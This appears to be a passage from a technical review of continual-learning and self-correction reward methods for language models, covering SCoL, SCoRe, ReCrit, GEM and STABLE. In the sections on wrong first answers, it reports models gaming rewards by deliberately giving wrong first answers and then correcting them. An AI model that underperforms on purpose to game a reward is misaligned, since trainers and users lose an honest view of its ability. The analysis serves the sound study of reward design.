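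Retention fell steadily over the training rounds without the penalty but stayed nearly level with it. The penalty seems mainly to have stopped the selector from learning harmful choices in pursuit of acquisition, since retention did not rise much above its starting level.

### Would it have been better to leave the model alone?

By the end of the stream, the penalised model answered 20.46% of the questions on earlier passages correctly, while the untouched model answered 28.17% from what it already knew. On these questions, the penalised model had lost more old knowledge through the updates than it kept of the new. SCoL's guard set contains only passages from the stream, and Wang and colleagues report no test of other skills, such as arithmetic or programming, so it is unknown how much else the updates damaged.

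The method's own reward leads to the same conclusion. SCoL's forgetting, measured as acquisition minus retention, is about 14.9 points, so its reward on these final averages is 35.40 − 14.9λ, where λ is the weight on forgetting. The untouched model forgets nothing and scores 28.17 at any λ. The edited model is ahead only if λ is below about 0.5, and the experiment used 1. This is only a rough check, because the program scores each step during training rather than the final averages. The model also has no real option to skip an update. It may list fewer than ten layers, but an empty list counts as a malformed answer and almost always loses its comparisons.

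The fixed rule of always updating the last ten layers needs no reward, candidates or selector, yet its retention was within half a point of SCoL's. SCoL's acquisition was 6.6 points higher, but the version without the penalty had nearly all of that advantage too. The penalty was useful because it let the model combine high acquisition with good retention, but the simpler fixed rule retained about as much.

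A heavier forgetting penalty would favour the fixed rule, which loses only about 8.7 points to forgetting. At λ = 2, the final averages give the fixed rule a reward of 11.4 and SCoL a reward of 5.5. A selector trained at λ = 2 might choose different layers and do better.

The training settings may have lowered all the absolute figures. In this experiment, training on every passage at once left the model slightly worse than before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on statements but testing with questions. But Zweiger and colleagues also trained on statements and tested with questions, and their model's accuracy on 200 passages rose from 32.7% to 43.8%. They used the base version of the model, five self-edits per passage, a different grader and a learning rate five times as high. Better settings might therefore have produced a stronger baseline and perhaps changed the penalty's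 effect.

### Which layers did it pick?

Both selectors favoured the last layer and rarely chose layers 8 and 9. Wang and colleagues compared the selectors' lists with the layers' *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the loss on a text responds to changes in the weights. Ten layers picked at random would include 35.7% of the most sensitive ones on average. The lists included 45.1% with the penalty and 41.0% without it.

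The comparison used the new passage, so it can help explain why the updates taught the model something, but it is weaker as an explanation of retention. To explain retention, it would help to know whether the chosen layers matter little to the old passages, and a layer could easily matter to both. The paper also doesn't report acquisition and retention for ten random layers, which would show how much comes from choosing layers well and how much from changing only part of the model.

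### Smaller units, smaller effects

A layer consists of an attention module and a second module that processes each token separately, and these in turn contain seven weight matrices, called projections. Wang and colleagues also let the model choose at these finer levels, with limits of 20 modules, 70 projections or 100 projections:

| Unit and limit | Acquisition, λ = 0 → 1 (%) | Retention, λ = 0 → 1 (%) |
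|---|---|---|
| Layers, 10 | 34.30 → 35.40 | 14.64 → 20.46 |
| Modules, 20 | 36.61 → 35.10 | 19.45 → 20.21 |
| Projections, 70 | 31.40 → 24.70 | 14.50 → 16.60 |
| Projections, 100 | 29.50 → 29.80 | 17.00 → 20.00 |

Retention was higher with the penalty in all four settings, by 2.9 points on average, which is some evidence that the effect is real. However, the headline result is the largest of the four gains, and the paper gives no standard errors for the other three. If their errors are similar to that of the headline result, none of the three would be distinguishable from chance on its own. Wang and colleagues say they chose whole layers for the main experiment because training was more stable there.

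At the module level, the penalty raised retention by less than a percentage point. The selector had already reached 19.45% without it, so switching from layers to modules raised retention almost as much as adding the penalty did at the layer level.

With 70 projections, the model learned much less with the penalty than without it. Forgetting fell by 8.8 points, from 16.9 to 8.1, but 6.7 of those points came from having learned less in the first place. Wang and colleagues think the projection settings may be weak in general because a 7-billion-parameter model struggles to write such long lists in the required format, which makes its choices noisy.

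### Does longer training make the choices less varied?

Wang and colleagues continued for two more rounds and counted how many different lists the model wrote for the 100 test passages. The text of the paper and the row labels of its table disagree about which version lost more variety. According to the text, the penalised layer selector fell from 82 different lists to 5, while the other kept 33. The table attaches these figures to the opposite versions. A separate table of round-two results agrees with the text, so the row labels are probably the wrong way round. With the labels corrected, acquisition and the number of different lists were:

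| Version | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, with penalty | 35.40%, 82 lists | 36.50%, 5 lists |
| Layers, without penalty | 34.30%, 85 lists | 39.10%, 33 lists |
| Modules, with penalty | 35.10%, 100 lists | 11.00%, 63 lists |
| Modules, without penalty | 36.60%, 95 lists | 27.60%, 7 lists |

Even then, the module-level results don't match the text, which describes an effect in the same direction. At that level, the penalised version kept far more variety than the unpenalised one. If the printed labels are right after all, both comparisons reverse and still point in opposite directions. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a penalty makes the model's choices less varied.

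The loss of variety may not matter, either. The layer selector did slightly better with 5 lists than it had with 82. It may have mostly learned a general rule about which layers are good to update, which would fit the strong performance of the last ten layers. The penalised module selector failed in another way, with its acquisition falling to 6.70% in round three while it was still writing 99 different lists.

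The paper gives no retention figures for these extra rounds. In round four, acquisition at the layer level was 2.6 points lower with the penalty, so the penalty may start to reduce new learning as training continues.

### The text of the update may matter more

Zweiger and colleagues suggested a penalty for a system that writes its own training text. SCoL fixes the text and varies only the layers, so their suggestion remains untested in its original form. There is reason to think the text matters more than the layers.

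In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts one after another into Qwen3-4B, with no reward or penalty for remembering them. When every update repeated a fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts. When every update used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and practical consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

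A second experiment separated the effects of earlier and later updates. O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, then ten others, and changed the style of the examples independently for the first fact and the later ones. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1). Retention of an old fact therefore depends mostly on how the model learns new ones.

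That is encouraging for a regression penalty on self-edits, because if candidate texts differ this much in the harm they do, a reward that includes the harm can favour the less harmful ones. In SCoL, all ten candidates train on the same text, so the penalty can only influence which part of the model is updated.

Another natural comparison would have been to train again on the earlier passages, which SCoL uses only for scoring. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that when a model updated itself on six tasks in sequence, mixing in old material raised retention of first-task recall from 19.3% to 84.8%.

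### Long documents and the likelihood reward

Wang and colleagues tried the likelihood version on LongBench v2, a collection of long documents with questions that require reasoning over the text. The program cut each document into segments of 2,048 tokens and updated the model on one segment at a time. The model then had to answer the questions without the document. Training used ten documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the test used 40 others of that length and 20 of up to 64,000 tokens.

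| Method | Shorter documents (%) | Longer documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, no document | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| Whole document in the prompt | 38.0 | 35.5 |
| Training on all segments at once | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Training segment by segment, all layers | 36.5 | 23.0 |
| SCoL | 42.3 | 37.0 |

Here SCoL does beat the untouched model, but there is no run with λ = 0 to show how much of the result is due to the penalty. Much of the advantage over ordinary segment-by-segment training may come from changing fewer layers, as it did with the fixed rule on short passages. The reported standard errors, about 1 point or less, are also very small for tests of 40 and 20 documents. They presumably reflect variation among the model's ten answers to each question, but not variation from the choice of test documents.

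On longer documents, SCoL's final likelihood fell further below that of a model trained on everything at once. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty limits what the model learns as the stream grows, and suggest adjusting λ to the length of the document. That is plausible, but testing it would again require a comparison with λ = 0.

A penalty based on likelihood may also understate forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a plain statement of each fact and found 54 cases, all with repeated statements, in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained, so a penalty on that measure would have counted less than a third of the gain as lost.

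### What it costs to score an update

A reward based on human preferences usually takes one pass through a scoring model. SEAL has to train and test a copy of the model for each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds according to Zweiger and colleagues. SCoL takes a similar time, with a round of ten candidates for each of 50 passages lasting about 4.3 hours, or 31 seconds per candidate.

The penalty requires more testing as the stream gets longer. Scoring acquisition alone takes about 2,500 answers per round (500 candidates with five questions each). Re-testing every earlier passage brings the total to about 64,000, and doubling the length of the stream would roughly quadruple that total. More hardware can test the candidates for one passage in parallel, but the next passage has to wait until the program has committed the winning candidate. After training, this testing is unnecessary because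 the model writes a single list and applies it.

### Only two values of λ

Wang and colleagues tested λ = 0 and λ = 1. There seems to be no published sweep over other values and no independent replication. The experiment therefore can't show where a heavier penalty would begin to suppress learning, or whether weighting a lost point more heavily than a gained one would protect more knowledge.

The most closely related work, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), adds a retention term to the reward for each answer in visual tasks. The term shrinks as the answer's probability drifts from what the previous model would have given it, and λ limits how much the term can change the total reward. Because this method scores answers by drift, whereas SCoL penalises weight updates for lost accuracy, its best λ would be a poor guide to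 the best λ for SCoL.

A proper sweep of λ looks feasible. Training three separate selectors for each of five λ values, with two rounds per selector, would take about 130 hours at the speed that Wang and colleagues report. Each test on 100 passages would add one to two hours.

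## Does punishing right-to-wrong changes help models revise their answers?

A reward can penalise a model as soon as it drops a right answer during a conversation, without a guard set or trial updates. Several groups have trained models with rewards of this kind. Success would not show that a model forgets less across training, because learning to stand by right answers only teaches it how to handle doubt, and it could forget half the chemistry it knew in the process. The experiments are still useful because they show what happens when the penalty applies to individual answers, and how a model can learn to benefit from it.

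Call a change from wrong to right a *repair*, and a right answer that turns wrong a *spoiled* one.

### A bonus for beating the first answer

The best-known early method is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tested on Google's Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model solves a problem, then is told there might be an error and asked to rewrite its solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Without SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from wrong to right on 4.6% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and from right to wrong on 15.8%, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

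Kumar and colleagues found that rewarding a correct second answer improved both answers but did not increase the gain from the first to the second. The model learned to give its best first answer and then not change it. On the training problems, this strategy earns as much reward as real revision, so the reward does not favour revising.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a KL penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. In the second, both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also gets a bonus of

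α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two answers and α is 10. The second answer then earns:

| First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −10 | 11 |
| Wrong | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The bonus adds 10 points for correcting a wrong answer and subtracts 10 for spoiling a right one. Getting the second answer right is therefore worth 11 points more than getting it wrong, whether or not the first answer was right. In the terms used for updates, this is a penalty weight of 1 with larger rewards and penalties. At any α, a model choosing between two answers does best to give the one more likely to be right.

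### How much did the bonus contribute?

The results on mathematics and on the HumanEval programming test were as follows. Repaired and spoiled answers are shares of all problems.

| Test | Accuracy, first → second (%) | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6 → 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7 → 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
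| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 → 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In mathematics, the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. The gain from a second attempt improved by 15.6 points, 14.4 of which came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model corrected six more problems out of 500, though it also had fewer wrong answers to correct (it corrected 14.5% of them, against about 10% before training). In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers, which accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points. The same bonus probably had different effects because the untrained models had different faults.

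Most of this improvement remained without the bonus. Removing it lowered second-attempt accuracy in mathematics from 64.4% to 62.6%, a difference of nine problems, and reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6. Leaving out the first stage lowered performance slightly more. A model trained only on single attempts still lost 2.4 points when it tried again. Kumar and colleagues don't break these ablations down into repairs and spoiled answers, so the results don't show whether the bonus worked by preventing losses or by encouraging repairs.

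A low rate of right-to-wrong changes is weak evidence by itself that a model revises well. One of the supervised methods in the same paper reduced that rate to zero, but its rate of wrong-to-right changes was also zero. Accuracy was 55.0% on both the first and second attempts because the model had practically stopped revising its answers.

SCoRe may also need a model that can already revise to some extent. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the KL penalty on first answers made training collapse in small models, and the reward fell to zero. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a wrong second answer, that answer was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini.

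### Four outcomes with different prices

ReCrit, the method that Xu and colleagues developed for the critical exchanges described in the first section, does charge more for a loss than it pays for a gain, though the asymmetry is easy to miss. The comment on the model's first answer may be hostile, neutral or approving, and the program picks it at random, so its tone carries no information about whether the answer was right. The reward depends on both answers:

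| First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The reward is 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer and −1.0 for spoiling a right one. Leaving an answer unchanged scores 0.6 if it was right and −0.1 if it was wrong. Compared with making no change, spoiling a right answer loses 1.6 and repairing a wrong one gains 1.1. The effective penalty weight is therefore about 1.45 (1.6/1.1), even though the rewards for the two changes are equal in size. Under the threshold rule for risky changes, a model choosing between two answers, one of which must be right, should switch only if it thinks the new one has at least a 59% chance of being right.

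Even a small penalty for staying wrong affects how often the model corrects its answers. In a test of different values, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 increased wrong-to-right changes from 3.48% to 5.09%, while a penalty of 0.4 sharply reduced them and increased right-to-wrong changes. A penalty of 0.4 lowers the effective penalty weight from 1.45 to 1.14, which makes switching answers more attractive in general. That explains the additional right-to-wrong changes but not the drop in wrong-to-right changes. Xu and colleagues think the model began to overreact to criticism.

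Group normalisation also distorts the rewards. Suppose a model makes four attempts at one question, and two are right throughout while two go from wrong to right. The rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, so after normalisation the attempts that kept a right answer get an advantage of −1 and those that corrected a wrong one get +1. Training then makes the model less likely to keep a right answer, even though all four attempts ended with the right answer. A reward for the final answer alone would have given no training signal for this group. Xu and colleagues count the wider spread of rewards as an advantage of their method, but in groups like this one the added signal trains the wrong behaviour.

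### More repairs, and more spoiled answers

Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for the right answer reached only 40.54% on the smaller model. Separating the two kinds of change gives a less flattering picture:

| Model and subject | Repaired, before → after (%) | Spoiled, before → after (%) |
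|---|---|---|
| 4B, chemistry | 1.0 → 16.5 | 1.5 → 6.0 |
| 4B, biology | 0.0 → 18.0 | 1.2 → 7.0 |
| 4B, earth science | 0.0 → 22.8 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| 9B, chemistry | 3.0 → 12.5 | 2.5 → 4.5 |
| 9B, biology | 1.7 → 14.5 | 2.3 → 5.2 |
| 9B, earth science | 3.6 → 13.6 | 3.2 → 4.0 |

Changes from right to wrong answers became more common in all six cases. The complete system is better at science questions under criticism because it corrects far more answers than it spoils, but a user who cares most about keeping right answers would have been better off with the untrained model.

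The blame seems to lie outside the reward. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and averaged the results over the three subjects:

| Version | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) | Accuracy after criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward for the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
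| Adjusted weights for the outcomes | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Separate finalisation model | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

A reward for the final answer made the model change its mind more often in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Distinguishing the four outcomes brought the largest single improvement. The next row comes closest to testing unequal weights. Adjusting the weights reduced right-to-wrong changes by 1.16 percentage points and wrong-to-right changes by 0.27 points, as one would expect from a heavier penalty for right-to-wrong changes. The effect is small, however, because the three tests together have only about 620 questions, and 1.16 points is roughly seven of them.

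Up to the second-last row, the training had the effect the penalty was meant to produce. The trained model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did, and it corrected almost three times as many wrong answers.

### What does the finalisation model do?

The last row adds a second language model of the same size, which reads the question and the answers from the exchange, reasons briefly, and chooses the option that is graded. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to put answers into a consistent form, and some of the extra wrong-to-right changes may be right answers that the grader could not read before. But reformatting should rarely turn right answers into wrong ones, and the share of answers that went from right to wrong nearly tripled, so the second model must be answering some of the questions afresh.

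The finalisation model contributes 2.6 of the 10.2 points by which accuracy improved, so the reinforcement learning is responsible for at most 7.6. Its share of the 4-billion-parameter model's 13-point gain is unknown. It raises the share of answers changed from wrong to right by 5.4 points and the share changed from right to wrong by 2.9 points, so it is worth using only if spoiling a right answer matters less than about 1.9 times as much as fixing a wrong one.

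### When a wrong first answer pays better

When a reward depends on both the first and revised answers, the model may learn to give a first answer that leads to a higher reward, without getting better at judging criticism.

A penalty alone can be enough. Say that only the final answer earns a point, and that spoiling a right answer costs an extra α = 5. The model spoils 10% of its right first answers and repairs 50% of its wrong ones. On average, the two starting points are then worth

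starting right: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

starting wrong: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The model does better by getting the first answer wrong. Without the penalty, starting right would be worth 0.9, but starting wrong becomes the better option once α exceeds 4. The designer meant the penalty to protect right answers, but it can apply only when the first answer is right, so it gives the model a reason to start with a wrong one.

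The incentive to start with a wrong answer weakens if the penalty makes the model spoil fewer right ones. At a spoiling rate of 2%, starting right is worth 0.88, well above the value of an honest mistake. But a model that has already worked out the right answer can withhold it and give it on the second try almost every time. Under a pure penalty, this strategy earns close to 1, which is no more than a right answer earns if the model reliably keeps it. A bonus for repairs lets the strategy earn more than that. Under SCoRe's formula with α = 5, a certain repair earns 6, while a right answer that stays right earns 1.

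Everything then depends on whether training credits the first answer with what happens after it. In SCoRe it doesn't. Each answer learns only from its own reward, so a right first answer earns its point whatever follows. If the first answer received credit for the whole exchange, the total at α = 10 would be

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = 11*r*₂ − 9*r*₁

and a right first answer would cost 9 points. (The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but nothing cancels the second answer's potential at the end, so it can change which behaviour earns most.) Kumar and colleagues did try crediting the first answer with 80% of the second one's reward, at α = 1. There the first answer keeps a small positive weight of 0.2, and the model fell back on not revising at all.

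A model could also exploit ReCrit by deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it, since the reward is 1.0 for correcting an answer and 0.6 for keeping a correct one. ReCrit concentrates the update on the second answer, and the results show no sign of this behaviour. Average first-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the smaller model and rose by 1.3 points in the larger one.

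### Models that gave wrong answers on purpose

The trick occurs in practice. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about images. The model wrote a first answer, a marker that opens the correction, and a second answer in one response, so a single reward applied to the whole text, including the first answer.

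The reward came from an earlier method. It gave 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Here too, a right second answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, whether or not the first answer was right. But correcting a wrong answer earns 0.25 more than being right both times.

After about 200 training steps, the model began to exploit the difference. One geometry problem gave two lengths in the ratio 2 to 5 and asked for the shorter when the longer was 25. In its reasoning, the model correctly reached 10, option B. It then gave D as its first answer, repeated the same steps and answered B. Training became unstable, and the model's overall reasoning got worse. The plain reward for a right final answer had the opposite fault, with accuracy before and after the correction staying almost the same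 throughout, as with Gemini.

Even a small bonus can have the same effect. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports that a self-correction bonus of only 0.1 led to extremely poor first attempts by a model trained to write the code behind a chart. If a bad first attempt isn't penalised, even a small bonus makes failing first and then correcting the answer the way to earn more reward. Counting the first attempt's score at half weight partly stabilised training.

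### Taking the first answer out of the reward

Ding and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward but changes which answers it trains. In the first stage, the reward trains only the second answer. The first serves as fixed context, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model's. In the second stage, the reward also trains the first answer, but only when both answers are right or both are wrong. When the model corrects a wrong first answer, the second answer still gets its full reward, but the first gets none of it.

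Examples of repairs were also scarce. Fewer than 1% of responses contained one, even when the prompt encouraged self-correction. The training program therefore takes eight responses to a question, pairs every first answer with every second answer to get 64 combinations, and picks extra examples so that good and bad outcomes balance. For instance, it can pair the first answer from a response that was wrong twice with the second answer from one that was right twice, which creates a repair the model never performed.

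The resulting model averaged 71.7% on seven image benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for the untrained model and 70.7% for the best standard reinforcement learning method. It scored 69.8% without the first stage and 67.4% without recombined examples. Recombining examples seems to matter more than protecting first answers, at least for accuracy, although no version removed the protection entirely while keeping everything else.

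The model improved on two text-only tests that the training data did not cover, while models trained with standard methods did not improve and sometimes got worse. The reward had no term for text-only skills, so this is not evidence for a regression penalty, but it does suggest that a model can learn to revise its answers without forgetting those skills.

### Holding firm against an opponent

A model that stops changing right answers to wrong ones when it rereads them may still give in to an argument. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested this with 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other language models, that argued against each answer. Their training method has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the objection is valid, and answer again. The model is penalised 0.5 for giving up a right answer and 0.5 for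 refusing a valid objection. Abbasloo and Cheng made the penalties equal because they argue that penalising only the first would make the model's answers more stable but weaken its ability to revise them.

The reward scheme discourages deliberate mistakes by scoring the first answer as well as the final one. A right answer that survives the objection earns 1 as the first answer and 1 as the final answer, for a total of 2. A wrong first answer earns nothing, and the final answer can then earn at most 2, only in the hardest case, where the objection is also wrong. A correct ruling adds 0.4 in either case. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong can therefore never earn more than getting it right and keeping it.

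For Qwen3-8B, the shares of all questions on which the model gave up a right answer, and its final accuracy, were:

| Training | Right answers given up (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| SCoRe, re-implemented | 12.2 | 64.9 |
| Second attempt with a penalty for spoiling, no opponent | 15.0 | 60.7 |
| Full method | 1.0 | 73.5 |
| Full method, no reward for the ruling | 2.9 | 70.5 |

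The third row shows that the penalty, like a guard set, protected performance only in the situation where it applied. During training, that model was penalised for every right answer it changed to a wrong one, and it learned to leave its answers alone when nobody objected. When it faced an opponent, however, it gave up more right answers than the untrained model did.

The full method also makes the model less likely to accept a correct challenge, despite its equal penalties. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, it kept its answer 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, it ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model keeping its answers more often, but not all of it. A model that ignored challenges altogether would have the same odds of keeping its answer whether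 it was right or wrong. The untrained model's odds were 6.0 times as high when it was right, and the trained model's were 9.1 times as high. The trained model also did better when both versions received the same first answer and the same objection from Gemini-3.8-flash, with a final accuracy of 66.4% compared with 52.3% for the untrained model.

Which model is better depends on how often its critics are right. On these averages, the trained model does better if it is right in at least 46% of the disputes where exactly one side is right. It probably meets that threshold with a student checking homework, but it may not with an expert correcting its mistakes, who would find the untrained model easier to correct.

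## Do hard limits, replay or staying close to the old model work better?

A regression penalty uses old questions only to produce a score. A trainer who has such questions could also reject every update that lowers the score too far, or train on old material again, which is called *replay*. Keeping the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version does not require old questions. Of these methods, replay has the strongest support in experiments on language models, but nobody seems to have compared it with a regression penalty on the same model and tasks.

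| Method | What it protects | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression penalty | Scores on the guard set, at a price | Guard set, reference scores, λ | Repeated testing, some new learning |
| Hard limit | Scores on the guard set, up to a fixed drop | Guard set, reference scores, a limit | Repeated testing, useful updates lost |
| Replay | Replayed tasks and, to some extent, similar ones | Old examples, or a model that can write them | More training, or fewer new examples |
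| KL penalty | The old model's way of answering the training prompts | A copy of the old model | Some new learning |
| Distillation from saved copies | Skills that the copies had | The copies and old prompts | Storage and extra training |

### From a price to a limit

Suppose a trainer wants the largest possible gain *g* on a new task but will accept a drop *f* of at most ε points on an old one. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximise

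*g* − λ(*f* − ε)

and to adjust λ until the drop stays within the limit. For any given λ, the term λε is the same for every update, so this formula ranks updates exactly as the penalty *g* − λ*f* does. In this role λ is the constraint's *multiplier*, the extra gain that one more point of permitted loss would buy.

With a penalty, the designer chooses the weight λ on each point lost on old tasks, and the size of the loss depends on the new task. A limit fixes the largest loss instead, so its multiplier, the penalty weight that would lead to the same update, varies by task. Suppose an update that loses *f* points on old tasks can gain at most 10√*f* points on the new one. A limit of 4 points then allows a gain of 20, and a penalty with λ = 2.5 leads to the same update. If the next task allows a gain of 20√*f*, the same λ leads to a loss of 16 points. The limit still holds the loss to 4, and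 its multiplier rises to 5.

A limit of 4 points allows a drop of 3 without penalty, so it acts like a tolerance followed by an unlimited penalty. It can also select an update that no penalty proportional to the drop would select. Suppose three candidate updates have gains of 2, 5 and 12 points and drops of 0, 3 and 5. A limit of 4 selects the second. With a penalty of λ per point of drop, the third scores higher than the second whenever λ is below 3.5, and the first scores higher than the second whenever λ is above 1, so no value of λ selects the second.

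A program can adjust the penalty weight during training. Early work on training language models from human preferences did this with the KL penalty, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training. At each step, a controller compared the measured KL divergence with a target and changed the weight by up to 2%. If the divergence stayed well above the target, the weight would double in 35 steps. The controller could adjust λ in the same way, using the drop in performance on a guard set instead of the KL divergence, though there seems to be no published test of this on language models.

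*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, starts from a limit on lost performance. It defines the loss on each earlier task as the expected reward right after learning that task minus the expected reward now, and shows that the KL divergence on old prompts bounds this loss. Measuring that divergence would require old data and answers from the old model, so the method instead constrains the weights to keep the new model close to the old one.

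### Forbidding any rise in the old loss

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes the classic hard limit, known as GEM. The method stores some examples from each old task. While the model learns a new task, its loss (the error that training reduces) on those examples is allowed to fall but not rise.

Checking this does not require a trial update. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g* is the gradient for the new task and *g*ₖ the gradient for old task *k*, a small step leaves the old task unharmed as long as

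*g* · *g*ₖ ≥ 0

When the product is negative, GEM replaces *g* with the nearest vector that passes the test for every old task. In a model with two weights, if *g* is (3, −1) and *g*ₖ is (0, 2), their product is −2, so GEM adds half of *g*ₖ and gets (3, 0), whose product with *g*ₖ is zero. The one half is a multiplier, because training on the new loss plus half the old loss would give the same step. GEM works out a separate λ for each old task at every step, and that λ is zero when the tasks don't conflict.

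On 20 tasks that each showed handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, GEM reached 86% average accuracy after one pass through the data, with a backward transfer of +5 points. Plain training reached 53%, with a backward transfer of −8 points. Training on all the tasks shuffled together reached 83%, so GEM's limit did not visibly reduce new learning. GEM was slower, however, because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step. In two experiments on digits, it took 7 and 12 times as long as plain training.

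These networks were tiny and trained with supervised learning. The check is also stricter than the limit it replaces. The original limit compares the old loss with its value before the new task began, so the loss could fall and then return to that value. The step-by-step check forbids any rise, even a temporary one that would lead to a better model. In reinforcement learning, a trainer would also have to estimate *g*ₖ from sampled answers, and the noise could easily change the sign of the product.

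### Keeping only updates that are probably harmless

*Safe policy improvement* is a family of reinforcement-learning methods for when trying out a bad policy would have serious consequences. The trainer calculates a cautious, low estimate of the new policy's performance and replaces the old policy only if that estimate at least matches the old policy's performance.

On a small guard set, this rule rejects nearly every update. With 100 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the measured change has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. To be 95% sure that the model has lost nothing, the trainer would need to see the old score rise by 5.2 points, and an update with no effect on the old skill would pass only one time in twenty. With a tolerance of 2 points and 1,550 questions, such an update passes about 80% of the time. The significance test of Kübler and colleagues has the opposite fault and lets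 most real damage through when there are few questions. Which fault is worse depends on whether the trainer can undo a bad update.

### Shrinking an update until it fits

Hoy and Celik put a hard limit on whole updates in STABLE, which builds on SEAL. After each self-edit, a gate measures the damage to earlier passages in one of three ways:

- the drop in accuracy, with a limit of 7 percentage points;
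- the rise in the number of bits per token that the model needs to encode its own answers, with a limit of 0.08 (about a 5% fall in the typical probability of a token);
- the KL divergence from the earlier model, with a limit of 0.7 bits per token.

If an update exceeds its limit, the program can multiply the LoRA change by a factor between 0.1 and 1 and test the weaker version. It uses five tests to search for the largest factor that stays within the limit. If it finds none, the gate rejects the update.

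Hoy and Celik ran each gate 12 times on sequences of eight edits to Qwen2.5-7B. The first edit in each sequence had no earlier passages to protect, which left 84 decisions per gate. The accuracy gate accepted 43 edits in full, shrank 41 and rejected none. The KL gate accepted 60 in full, shrank 15 and rejected 9.

The headline result is a "cumulative" gain of 0.397 with the accuracy gate, which the conclusion of the paper describes as a 40% improvement. That figure adds up the gains on eight passages. On average, the final model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly and the unedited model 33.5%, a gain of 5 points. The main text also shows only the better of two evaluations for each gate and describes their conditions as identical, but the appendix lists a different limit for each:

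| Gate and limit | Sum of eight gains | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7 points | +0.397 | +5.0 |
| Accuracy, 10 points | +0.330 | +4.1 |
| Bits, 0.08 | +0.216 | +2.7 |
| Bits, 0.06 | +0.147 | +1.8 |
| KL, 0.7 | +0.154 | +1.9 |
| KL, 0.5 | −0.201 | −2.5 |

A stricter limit helped the accuracy gate and hurt the other two gates. If the eight scores are roughly independent, each total has a standard error of about 0.2, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The two accuracy limits may also have had nearly the same effect at first, because with about five questions per passage, as in the SCoL experiments, losing one answer at the second edit is a 20-point drop, which exceeds both limits. Consistent with this, each limit shrank six of the twelve second edits.

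The paper reports no run without a gate, so the experiment can't show that gating preserved anything. Unlike SCoL's model, the accuracy-gated model finished with a higher score than the unedited one, but it had absorbed only 8 passages, rather than 100.

A KL limit on each step can still allow a larger total change. The gate appears to compare each edit with the model just before it, rather than with the original. With a limit of 0.7 bits per token, the final model ended 1.56 bits per token from the original.

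### Training on old material again

OpenAI used a form of replay in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Reinforcement learning from human preferences had lowered its scores on public language tests. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, gives the repaired objective, which in words is

reward − λ × KL divergence + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

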